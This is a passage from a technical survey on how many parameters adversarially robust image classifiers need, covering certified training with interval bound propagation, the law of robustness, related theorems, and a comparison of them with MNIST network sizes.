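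Schott and colleagues wanted robust networks to fail only on images that people also find ambiguous, and by that standard they considered MNIST unsolved. Tramèr and Boneh argued for keeping MNIST as a benchmark because resisting several kinds of attack at once remains hard. The 2017 experiment on network size, however, used only L-infinity attacks, and MNIST is unusually easy to defend against those.

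### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program called a verifier proves that the network gives the right answer under every perturbation within the budget. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best attack.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best current training methods for certification rely on interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker can give it, then computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the right answer is higher than the highest possible score of any other, this proves that the attacker cannot make the network misclassify the image.

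The earlier network with two hidden units, which separates three two-pixel images at a budget of 0.1, shows how this works. It answers B if ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2) + ReLU(0.8 − x₁ − x₂) is below 0.075. For the B image (0.5, 0.45), the attacker can move x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.55. Each unit can then output anything from 0 to 0.05, so IBP bounds the sum at 0.10 and cannot certify the image. The true maximum is 0.05, because the first unit reaches its maximum at x₁ = 0.6 and the second at x₁ = 0.4. IBP misses this because it bounds each unit separately, even though both take the same x₁ as input.

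A more thorough verifier can split the problem into two cases at x₁ = 0.5. If x₁ is at most 0.5, the first unit outputs 0, and if x₁ is at least 0.5, the second unit outputs 0. The sum is at most 0.05 in both cases, which completes the proof. Verifiers combine such splits with better bounds, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by minimizing the loss computed from the bounds, sometimes mixed with the loss on unaltered or attacked images. Early IBP training was stable only when the perturbation budget was raised gradually over hundreds of passes through the data. Similar schedules made adversarial training work for small networks that had otherwise failed.

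Ding and colleagues used the older method of Wong and Kolter, at a budget of 0.3, on a network with the same layout as the 166,406-parameter one in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*. They proved a robust accuracy of 97.0% on the rounded digits, but only 62.3% on the original digits.

Newer methods produce more robust networks on the original digits. The best network in the AutoAttack evaluation at this budget came from certified training and kept 93.96% accuracy, against 88.50% for the 2017 network. The 93.96% figure is an upper limit on the robust accuracy a verifier could prove for that network. Recent work mostly uses bigger networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, follows the usual practice of training a seven-layer convolutional network for MNIST at budgets of 0.1 and 0.3. Kaulen and colleagues found that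 careful tuning improves many older methods, and that recent progress has been smaller than researchers had claimed, especially at large budgets.

Certifying a network shows that its size is sufficient for the certified accuracy, but not that a smaller network would fail. Certified training also requires the network to be robust in a way that the verifier can prove. The two-unit network is robust on all three images, but IBP cannot certify all three with any cutoff in place of 0.075, because its upper bound for the B image is 0.10 and the attacker can lower the sum for the A images to 0.10. A network that IBP can certify may therefore need to be larger than one that is only robust.

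Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that, at a perturbation budget of 0.1, one verifier certified 88% for a network trained with a matching method but 42% for a network trained with a different one. A low certified figure can therefore result from a mismatch between the verifier and the training method, as well as from a fragile network.

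For the rounded digits, a much smaller network is enough, and the proof needs no verifier. The pair of threshold filters in the table above turns every attacked pixel back into a fixed value for black or white, so any naturally trained network placed behind them keeps its full natural accuracy at a budget of 0.3. The smallest network in the 2017 experiment, scale 1, reaches about 98% on the original digits with natural training and should do about as well on rounded ones. With the thresholds added, it would have fewer than 13,700 parameters, about a quarter as many as the scale-2 network that collapsed. The original digits are harder only because of their grey pixels. No comparable proof exists for them at this size, so the best evidence that such a small network can handle them is still the performance of the pruned networks under attack.

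## Theorems on how many parameters robustness requires

A theorem could rule out a small robust network where failed training runs cannot, because it can cover every setting of the weights. The best-known candidate is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 and compared with the MNIST jump. Under this law, fitting noisy data with a smooth function takes roughly d times as many parameters as fitting them at all, where d is the dimension of the data.

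### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. The law measures input changes by their Euclidean length (the L2 norm), not by the largest change to any pixel. A small L guarantees robustness. For example, if the sign of the output decides the class and the output for an image is 1, an attacker must move the image by at least 1/L to change the class.

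The law has four ingredients.

- There are n training examples, drawn independently. Each has an input x, made up of d numbers, and a label y between −1 and 1.
- The labels are noisy. The noise level, σ², is the average variance of y for a given x. The ideal prediction for x is the mean of y given x, and even that has an average squared error of σ².
- The functions under consideration form a class with p parameters, such as all networks with a given layout. The parameters have a limited size, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
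- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition on how much smooth functions can vary over the data.

With high probability over the training examples, every function in the class whose average squared error on them is at most σ² − γ then satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

L ≥ C · (γ/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here γ is any positive margin, and C depends only on how strongly isoperimetry holds. For L to stay near 1, p must be at least of order nd. Fitting the data without regard to smoothness takes only about n parameters, because solving n equations takes n unknowns.

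Suppose there are 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, with labels chosen by coin flip, so nd is 100,000. Up to constants and logarithms, the law gives these lower bounds.

| Parameters | Lower bound on L |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 5 |
| 25,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

Halving L takes four times as many parameters.

The law covers every function in the class, so a better training algorithm cannot get around it. But a large L does not imply low robust accuracy, because L is the steepest slope anywhere, and a function can be steep in one spot and flat around almost every image. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even though its average squared slope is exponentially small.

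### Noise, isoperimetry and the size of the weights

Without label noise, the law would be false. If every label equalled the first coordinate of its input, a function with one parameter could fit any number of examples with L = 1. Now suppose a simple rule assigns labels of 1 and −1, and 5% of them are flipped at random. The ideal predictions are 0.9 and −0.9, with an average squared error of 0.19. To get below 0.19 on the training set, a model must memorize some of the flips, and the law applies only to models that do.

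Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level might therefore avoid the need for a large model. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) studied regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which treats a very wide network as if its output were linear in its weights. They proved that, with early stopping, the error of such networks under attack shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate.

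Isoperimetry requires that, for some constant c, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

P(|f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

In high dimensions, a smooth function is therefore almost constant over most of the data. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, for example, the first coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, but its typical size is 0.01. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere satisfy the condition. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, so the data may form separate clusters. For data on some curved surfaces in a larger space, the law holds with the surface's dimension in place of d.

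*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers through their stability. It notes that assuming isoperimetry improves on the general bound for functions with bounded outputs only when L is below √(d/c), so the assumption doesn't help for very steep functions.

The law requires a limit on weight size because a real number can hold unlimited information. Without one, a single parameter could store 1,000 binary labels in its digits, and counting parameters would be meaningless. The law's bound depends only logarithmically on the size limit, so weights may grow as any fixed power of n and d.

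Bubeck and Sellke also showed that a three-layer network can violate the law if its weights are unrestricted. Their network has one adjustable parameter, which can be as large as 2 to the power 2^d. For up to n = (2^d)/100 random points on a sphere, it can match at least three quarters of the random labels with L of order d^1.5. In 100 dimensions, d^1.5 is 1,000, whereas √(nd/p) is about 10^15 for the largest n.

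Depth has a milder effect. For a network with D layers and bounded weights, the lower bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)). The dependence on D almost disappears if the layers together cannot amplify their input too strongly.

### The proof idea

Suppose there are 1,000 Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions, with c = 1 and each label set to 1 or −1 by a coin flip. How likely is a single function with L = 2, fixed before the data are seen, to fit every label exactly?

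If the mean of the function is zero or less, the function can equal 1 only where it exceeds its mean by at least 1. By isoperimetry, this happens with probability at most 2 exp(−100/8), or about 0.0000075. Around 500 inputs have the label 1, and all of them must fall in this region. The probability of that is about 10^−2,564. If the mean is positive, the same argument applies to the inputs labelled −1. In general, the probability is roughly exp(−nd/L²), apart from constants in the exponent.

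Now consider a class of N such functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times the chance for a single function (a union bound):

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

If L is much smaller than √(nd/log N), this is practically zero. In the example, the class needs about 10^2,564 functions to have a realistic chance.

A network's weights vary continuously, so the class of functions it can compute is infinite. Bubeck and Sellke therefore choose a finite grid of weight settings, fine enough that every function in the class with Lipschitz constant at most L has a close neighbour on the grid whose Lipschitz constant is also at most L. If a function fits the data well, its neighbour fits almost as well, so it is enough to show that no such neighbour fits well. With ten values for each of the p parameters, the grid has N = 10^p functions, so log N = p ln 10. A finer grid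 changes only the logarithmic factor. The weights must be bounded, because an unlimited range would need infinitely many grid points.

At ten values per parameter, the example gives a minimum of about 2,564 parameters, roughly a tenth of the 25,000 in the table. The difference comes from the constants and the logarithm that the table ignores. The law describes how fast the required number of parameters grows with n and d, but its numerical predictions can easily be off by a factor of ten.

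For an approximate fit, the proof uses the correlation between the function's outputs and the noise. If a function gets below the noise level by γ, the average product of its outputs and the noise must be at least γ/4. A fixed function's outputs vary by only about L/√d, so after subtracting their mean, the average product over n examples is typically about L/√(nd). The largest average product among N functions is about √(log N) times bigger. Requiring it to reach γ and replacing log N by p gives the law again.

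### Smooth interpolation with n(d+1) parameters

Bubeck and Sellke show that the bound is nearly tight by placing a bump on every training input. With bumps of radius 1/2, the function is

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · max(0, 1 − 2‖x − xᵢ‖)

Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart. With 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, the chance that any two are less than 1 apart is below 3%. If no two are that close, the bumps do not overlap, so the function equals yᵢ at xᵢ and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2. Storing the function takes d coordinates and one label per example, or n(d+1) = 101,000 numbers. The table's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for about that many parameters is 1, so the construction is within a small factor of the bound.

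With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto fewer dimensions and store only those coordinates. This brings the points closer together, so the bumps must be narrower and steeper. Bubeck and Sellke found that this construction follows the law's trade-off for almost the whole range between n and nd parameters.

This function does not generalize beyond its training set, because a new random point almost always lies outside every bump, where the output is 0. The law and the matching construction concern fitting the training examples smoothly, and neither guarantees good predictions on new data.

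### The two-layer conjecture

The law grew out of a conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020). They considered networks with one hidden layer of k neurons, inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, and random labels of 1 or −1. They conjectured that any such network that fits the data has L ≥ c√(n/k), for any Lipschitz activation function and weights of any size. Since the network has p ≈ kd parameters, this is the same rate as √(nd/p).

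With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, about n/d = 100 neurons are enough to fit the labels, but L must be of order 10. To bring L down to order 1, the network needs about 10,000 neurons, one per example. That many suffice because the neuron 10 · ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) outputs 1 at xᵢ and 0 at all the other training inputs. Multiplying each neuron's output by the label of its example and adding the results gives a smooth fit.

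Bubeck and colleagues also trained networks on random data and measured the largest gradient at randomly drawn points. With n neurons, the largest gradient stayed roughly constant as the dimension d grew, and with 10n/d neurons it rose roughly in line with √d, as they had predicted.

In 2020 they could prove only special cases, such as n close to d. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved the conjecture for networks with bounded weights, and Bubeck and Sellke's theorem allowed much larger weights. Neither result covers weights of arbitrary size, which the original conjecture allows.

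Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* closed most of this gap in July 2026. It proves the conjectured bound up to one logarithmic factor, for Gaussian inputs and inputs on spheres in at least three dimensions. The theorem covers ReLU and every other continuous piecewise linear activation.

The proof uses a grid over functions because no finite grid can cover unlimited weights. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel. In one dimension, for example, 1,000 · ReLU(x) − 1,000 · ReLU(x − 0.001) has a slope of 1,000 between its two bends. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change its slope by at most 2L at a bend. Shmalo rewrites every network so that each bend appears only once, with a coefficient bounded in terms of L. A function with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore be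 described with moderate weights even if its original weights were huge, so a finite grid is enough.

Nobody has refuted the full conjecture, but it remains unproved because it has no logarithmic factor and includes smooth activations. For smooth activations, Shmalo proved the conjectured rate for networks with one neuron and, under conditions on n and d, for some slightly wider ones. In November 2026, *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) still described the conjecture for ReLU, the most common activation, as proved up to one logarithm.

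Bubeck and colleagues also conjectured that some activation allows L of order √(n/k) for every k between about n/d and n. They proved this for k near n and, with some restrictions, for k near n/d. For k between these extremes, their ReLU construction achieved only L of order n/k, times a logarithmic factor. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* later matched the law's rate with NTK models of two-layer networks, using activations that have the same value at x and −x and a slightly different measure of sensitivity.

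All these results concern existence. They apply to networks with a single hidden layer, however, and the MNIST networks have more.

### Networks that can fit any dataset robustly

Another measure of what robustness requires is the capacity an architecture needs to handle every possible dataset. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* measures this capacity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a class of classifiers can assign labels in every possible way. If a class can fit any n well-separated points in d dimensions with any labels, and keep those labels within a fixed Euclidean distance of each point, its VC dimension must be at least of order nd. Some networks can fit the points alone with a VC dimension of order n log n. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, nd is 100,000 and n log n is about 7,000.

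This theorem assumes neither noise nor isoperimetry, but it requires much more of the architecture than MNIST does. A network for MNIST has to handle only one set of labels, not every relabelling of the same images. VC dimension can also grow with depth, so a high VC dimension doesn't always require that many parameters.

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that a ReLU network with about nd parameters, times logarithmic factors, can robustly classify n well-separated training points. They also proved a lower bound of order √(nd) parameters for handling all such datasets. In the example, these bounds are about 100,000 and 300 parameters, and they did not determine where between them the true minimum lies.

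The earlier theorems on widths at which adversarial training provably works require much larger networks. The guarantee in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* can require a width exponential in d. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* reduced this to a polynomial.

### Tasks with an easy but fragile feature

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) distinguishes three reasons why robust classifiers might be hard to obtain: they might need more data, take more computation to find, or have to be more complex. Nakkiran isolates the third reason by constructing tasks that simple classifiers solve accurately but not robustly.

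The first task is nearly the one that Schmidt and colleagues used to study the amount of training data. Each pixel equals the label, 1 or −1, with probability 0.51, or its opposite with probability 0.49. With 40,000 pixels, their sum has a mean of 800 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is wrong only about 3 times in 100,000. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000, more than enough to reverse its sign. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier is reliably robust on this task. Rounding every pixel to 1 or −1 before summing restores the full accuracy, as it did in Schmidt and colleagues' task.

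Linear classifiers in this task trade accuracy for robustness, as the small MNIST networks seemed to. A classifier that uses a single pixel resists the attack, since a change of 0.5 cannot reverse the pixel's sign, but it is only 51% accurate. A majority vote of three pixels is slightly more accurate without an attack, but under attack it is right only when all three agree with the label, or 13% of the time. Nakkiran proved a general version of this trade-off for linear classifiers that sum a subset of the pixels. Limited capacity can therefore force a classifier to lose nearly all its accuracy to become robust, as Mądry and colleagues had suggested. But adding one rounding step removes the trade-off in this task, so the extra complexity needed for robustness can be very small.

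The second task requires far more parameters. The input consists of n random bits and one extra number, either 0 or ε, that faintly encodes the label, which is a function g of the bits. A classifier that reads the extra number is always right, but an attacker with a budget of ε can erase it, and the classifier must then compute g from the bits. If g is a random function, this practically requires a table with 2ⁿ entries, or about 10^15 for 50 bits, so a robust classifier is exponentially more complex than an accurate one.

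Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. A more realistic version would only require g to be too hard for networks of the size being used.

Li and colleagues used a similar idea to prove a lower bound on the network size needed for robust test accuracy. They place points on a grid in d − 1 dimensions, with K positions along each, and give every point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below it for the other. A linear classifier can separate the labels using that coordinate, but a small perturbation hides the difference, and the network must then encode the label of each of the K^(d−1) grid points. Li and colleagues proved that for some labellings, a ReLU network needs at least about K^((d−1)/6) parameters to get its robust test error below a fixed constant. With K = 10 and d = 61, this is 10^10 parameters.

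The bound concerns generalization, meaning error on the whole distribution and not just on a training set. It holds for every setting of the weights, so a network below the required size cannot reach low error however it is trained. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required size is exponential in k instead of d.

Li and colleagues conjecture that such limits explain why robust test accuracy is so much lower than robust training accuracy in practice. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) makes the related point that if fitting the training set robustly is much harder than just fitting it, robust accuracy on the distribution has an upper limit, which may be low.

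These lower bounds depend on labels that follow no pattern once the easy feature is gone. Handwritten digits are different because people can still read most attacked images by their shape. The pruned MNIST networks also reached about 90% robust accuracy on test images with only two filters in their first layer. MNIST therefore does not appear to be one of the tasks for which, as the theorems show, robustness can require exponentially many parameters.

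### When more parameters hurt

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found that extra parameters can reduce robustness on new data. They analysed random features models, which are two-layer networks that keep the first layer's random starting weights and train only the second layer. The labels are a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise, and an attacker may move each input by a Euclidean distance of ε. They derived an exact formula for the error under attack after adversarial training, in the limit where the numbers of features, examples and dimensions grow in proportion. Simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions closely matched the formula.

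Without an attack, more features eventually help, and the error is lowest with infinitely many. Under attack, this often changes.

- With noiseless labels and an ε of up to 0.5, the error is lowest at a finite number of features, somewhat above the number of examples.
- At an ε of 0.1, with at least ten examples per dimension, the best model in some settings has fewer features than examples.
- In their plots with three examples per dimension and an ε of 1 or more, the trained model is worse at every size than one that always predicts 0.

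The last result reflects the strength of the attack more than the number of parameters. With a noise variance of 0.5, always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 1.5, while even the true linear rule has an error of about 2.6 when an attacker can shift its output by 1. A constant prediction is therefore hard to beat with any number of parameters. The results for weaker attacks are better evidence that extra features themselves do harm.

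This does not contradict the law of robustness, which covers only models that fit their training data below the noise level. Hassani and Javanmard argue that a robust model may do better if it fits the training data less closely, because it must predict well throughout a neighbourhood of each example. A small model can then have a low Lipschitz constant and a higher training error. Their theorem is about generalization after a particular kind of training, while the law is about what a class of functions can represent.

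Having nd parameters is also not always sufficient for robustness, because the benefit of extra parameters can depend on how they are used in the model. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* proves that random features models trained in the ordinary way are not robust at any degree of overparametrization.

### Other data and other losses

Without isoperimetry, how much of the law still holds depends on the data. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant for any distribution on a bounded region. This bound lacks the original law's factor of d, so it does not show that a smooth fit needs more than about n parameters.

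Some loss is unavoidable because data can have far fewer real dimensions than coordinates. Suppose 1,000 inputs lie on a 100-dimensional sphere inside a 10,000-dimensional space. If the functions in the class use only that sphere's coordinates, the bump construction needs just 101 numbers per example, and L is still at most 2. With d = 10,000, the formula √(nd/p) would wrongly give L as about 10.

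Wu and colleagues also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for some data however many parameters the model has. The bound arises because the examples are crowded together. If 10,000 points fill a unit square, neighbours are about 0.01 apart, so a model needs slopes of order 100 to fit different labels to them. In high dimensions, crowding becomes a problem only when the number of examples is exponential in d.

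Peter studied data between these extremes, such as images with independent Laplace-distributed pixels, where large deviations are more common than isoperimetry allows but still exponentially rare. The original rate holds as long as the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. Beyond that, the bound weakens, and the number of parameters required for a smooth fit falls from order nd to order n√d. In a million dimensions, that is about a thousand parameters per example instead of a million. Peter also constructed data for which the weaker bound is accurate, but only for models with hundreds of millions of parameters per example.

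The original theorem uses squared error, while adversarial training on MNIST uses the logarithmic loss. This difference seems less important, because Bubeck and Sellke sketched an extension to other losses, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues have since extended laws of this type to a broad family of losses, including common classification losses.

### Pruned and distilled networks

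Small robust MNIST networks came from larger ones, but pruning a network does not avoid the law unless the original is exponentially large. Bubeck and Sellke proved a version for networks in which only s of the p weights are non-zero. This version replaces p with s, and p remains only in a logarithm. They draw the same conclusion for distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one.

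The logarithm appears because the choice of which weights to keep can store information about the labels. Kumar, Luo and Sellke made this more precise in 2024, according to Peter, by using an effective parameter count that includes the information the pattern of remaining weights carries about the data.

Pruning whole filters and units leaves an ordinary small network. If a pruned MNIST network has the same architecture as one that collapsed in direct training, the law gives the same lower bound for both, so it cannot explain why one is robust and the other gives a constant output. At most, the law could show that no network of that size fits the data smoothly, and whether it shows this for MNIST depends on the values chosen for the dimension and the noise.

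## The law of robustness compared with the MNIST numbers

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the 2017 curve in a discussion they call "highly speculative". For a Lipschitz constant near 1, the law requires about nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is their dimension. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million, 14 times the size of the largest network in the experiment. But handwritten digits do not vary in 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. This lowers the prediction to between 900,000 and 9 million parameters, which they round to 1 to 10 million.

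The robust networks in the experiment had 200,000 to 3 million parameters, so the predicted range overlaps the upper part of the observed range. Bubeck and Sellke judged the law's prediction "far from perfect" but much more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per training example, which gives 60,000 parameters.

That judgement fits the upper end of the curve, where the largest network has 55 parameters per image, but not the jump, which lies between 52,506 parameters (scale 2) and 206,954 (scale 4), or between 0.9 and 3.4 per image. The classical figure of 60,000 parameters is in this range, while the law's lowest prediction is more than four times 206,954.

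The classical rule does not explain the jump either. It concerns arbitrary labels, whereas the labels of handwritten digits follow a pattern. The network that Ye and colleagues pruned from scale 4 to scale 1 was robust with fewer parameters than there are training images.

### Estimates of MNIST's effective dimension

Most estimates of effective dimension rely on distances between neighbouring images. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, used only the two nearest neighbours of each image. In d dimensions, a fraction μ^(−d) of the points have a second neighbour more than μ times as far away as the first. The median ratio of the two distances is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.05 in 13. From these ratios, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 13.4 for 1,032 images of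 the digit 2. They based the estimate on random subsets of 300 to 500 images, because with more images the neighbours are closer together and small random variations inflate the estimate.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied a similar method to all ten digits. Their estimates of the intrinsic dimension ranged from 7 with three nearest neighbours to 13 with twenty. They checked the method on artificial dog pictures from a generator with ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates settled near 10.

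The method seems to do worse when the true dimension is high. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, tested it on artificial images with 100 known degrees of freedom, and it gave only 34 to 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. If a little noise pushes a digit off the surface on which real digits lie, the model's correction points back at almost a right angle to the surface. They counted the independent directions among many such corrections and subtracted that number from 784. This gave 98 and 100 on the artificial images. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, though these are the highest values among the images they tried for each digit.

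*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on the digit 1 alone. Seven gave estimates between 7.9 and 15.4, and the eighth gave 84.7.

Bubeck and Sellke's range of 15 to 150 therefore covers much of the disagreement. An effective dimension of 7 would lower the prediction to 420,000 parameters, still twice as many as the scale-4 network has. The predicted threshold would fall at scale 4 only if the dimension were about 3.4, half the lowest estimate.

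### Distance and the choice of norm

The law also depends on how far apart the data are. Neighbour ratios don't measure this, because they stay the same if all distances shrink by the same factor. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a d-dimensional sphere of radius r behaves as if it had dimension d/r². In pixel units, two images that differ completely in 50 pixels are about 7 apart, which is also the typical distance between two points on a sphere of radius 5. If the digits resembled such a sphere, 150 dimensions would count as 6.

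The prediction depends just as much on how smooth a robust classifier has to be. Suppose the output is 1 at an image and the attacker has to push it below 0. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the attack fails if the output changes by at most 1/0.3, or 3.3, per unit of L-infinity distance. Bubeck and Sellke's figure of nd is for a Lipschitz constant of 1, so allowing 3.3 divides the required number of parameters by 3.3², or 11. Combined with a radius of 5, the reduction is a factor of about 280, which leaves 3,200 to 32,000 parameters. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the prediction depends on units that the original comparison does not specify.

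The law measures distance in L2, while the MNIST attacks use L-infinity. The L2 length of a perturbation is never smaller than its largest change to a single pixel, so a function's L-infinity Lipschitz constant is at least as large as its L2 constant, and the law's lower bound holds for both. But the bound may be too weak for L-infinity, because the L-infinity constant can be up to 28 times the L2 constant (the square root of 784). Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version of the law holds for L-infinity, since their proof works for any norm in which the data satisfy isoperimetry. *An Exposition on the Universal Law of Robustness* lists this as an open problem.

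### Noise in the MNIST labels

The law applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level. MNIST has little noise in the usual sense, since people can read nearly all the digits. Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting the "difficult" part of the task as noise, measured by the error rate of good non-robust models on new images. That rate is a couple of percent for MNIST.

Noise this low weakens the bound. With two classes labelled 1 and −1, flipping 2% of the labels gives a noise variance σ² of 4 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.078. The law's bound on the Lipschitz constant contains the factor γ/σ, where γ is how far the training error lies below σ². A perfect fit gives γ = σ², so the factor is at most σ, or 0.28. Bubeck and Sellke's comparison leaves this factor out. Including it lowers the number of parameters required for a Lipschitz constant of 1 from nd to 0.078nd, which is between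 71,000 and 710,000. The scale-4 network lies inside that range.

Low noise also makes it unclear which networks the law covers. The most robust network that Ye and colleagues pruned to scale 1 misclassified 2.7% of the unaltered test images. If its training error was similar, that error was above a noise level of 2%, so the law does not restrict the network. The directly trained scale-4 network misclassified 1.85%, which is close to that level. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Mądry and colleagues reported the error on unaltered training images at each size, so nobody can tell which of the small networks the law covers.

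Bubeck and Sellke think a version of the law might hold without noise. They write that it would have to account for how learning algorithms behave as well as what networks can represent. Such a law would be more relevant to MNIST than the one they proved, because small robust networks exist for MNIST but ordinary training rarely finds them.

### Smoothness and robust test accuracy

The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while the 2017 experiment measured accuracy on attacked test images. Bubeck and Sellke connect the two by assuming that a model with small robust test error also has small training error and a small Lipschitz constant.

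The assumption about the Lipschitz constant fails for a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. On black and white digits, no attack with a budget of 0.3 can change its output, but its Lipschitz constant is infinite because the output can jump when a pixel crosses 0.5. Robust MNIST networks also rely on thresholds, so they may be very steep in places that no permitted attack reaches. *An Exposition on the Universal Law of Robustness* raises the same objection in general terms and notes that many verification methods use the slope near each image instead of the steepest slope anywhere.

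The same change can improve robust accuracy while raising the Lipschitz bound. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that more training data reliably improves robust performance on MNIST. Under the law, four times as many images double the minimum Lipschitz constant of a network that fits them. Both can hold because extra images can help a network generalize while being harder to fit smoothly. Robust test accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for the Lipschitz constant in the law.

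### A gradual bound and a sudden jump

The table below gives the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for the five network sizes, simplified to √(nd/p) by leaving out constants, noise and logarithms. It also gives the accuracies that Ye and colleagues measured after direct adversarial training.

| Scale | Parameters | Bound, d = 15 | Bound, d = 150 | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
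| 1 | 13,514 | 8.2 | 26 | 11.35 |
| 2 | 52,506 | 4.1 | 13 | 11.35 |
| 4 | 206,954 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 91.38 |
| 8 | 821,706 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 93.51 |
| 16 | 3,274,634 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 94.65 |

The bound roughly halves with each doubling of the width, with no sharper drop between scales 2 and 4. The law could still produce a jump there if robustness required a Lipschitz constant below some cutoff, say 3 when d is 15, because a scale-2 network could not fit the data and stay below it. But the law does not specify a cutoff, and this one would wrongly rule out the robust pruned networks at scales 1 and 2.

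The collapsed networks satisfy the law. They are constant classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of zero, which the law allows because they do not fit the data. Small networks therefore behave loosely as the law suggests, since natural training fits the data accurately but does not make them robust, while adversarial training makes them smooth at the expense of the fit. But the law also allows a small, smooth network to have an error of only a few percent, just above the noise level. The collapsed networks have an error of 89%, so something other than the law must account for most of the lost accuracy.

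### The size of the constants

The formal theorem divides nd by a logarithm, so it is much weaker than the rule that a smooth fit takes nd parameters. For the scale-4 network, with weights between −1 and 1, this logarithm is about 90. Applying both the logarithm and the 2% noise level reduces the prediction to roughly 800 to 8,000 parameters, even with the theorem's unspecified constants set to 1. The smallest network in the experiment has 13,514 parameters, so a bound this low rules out none of the five sizes, and the small robust networks do not contradict the theorem.

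Strictly, the theorem does not cover MNIST at all. If the data are a mixture of k clusters, it requires that

10,000 · k · ln(8k/δ) ≤ nγ²

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With one cluster per digit and a δ of 5%, the left side is about 740,000. The right side cannot exceed 60,000, because γ is less than 1. At a noise level of 2%, the condition would require about 120 million images. Bubeck and Sellke did not try to make these constants small, and the true requirement may be far lower. Their comparison therefore tests whether the formula nd gives roughly the right size outside the conditions under which they proved the law.

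### Measuring Lipschitz constants directly

A fair test would add a known amount of label noise. One could take two digits, flip 10% of the training labels, train networks of many sizes until their squared error was half the noise variance, and measure each network's L2 Lipschitz constant. One would then repeat everything with a quarter of the images. If the law is close to tight, the smallest constant at each size should fall like 1/√p and rise like √n, so quadrupling both p and n should leave it unchanged. The test would need several training methods, because the law concerns the smoothest fit that a network can represent, and ordinary training may not find it.

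Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, came close to such a test. Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable in general, so they computed lower and upper bounds. The lower bound is the steepest slope at any training image, and the upper bound is the product of each layer's largest possible amplification. In a two-dimensional example, the bounds were 136 and 389, and a dense search of a million points found 144, so the lower bound was a much better estimate. For a large ImageNet network, the bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

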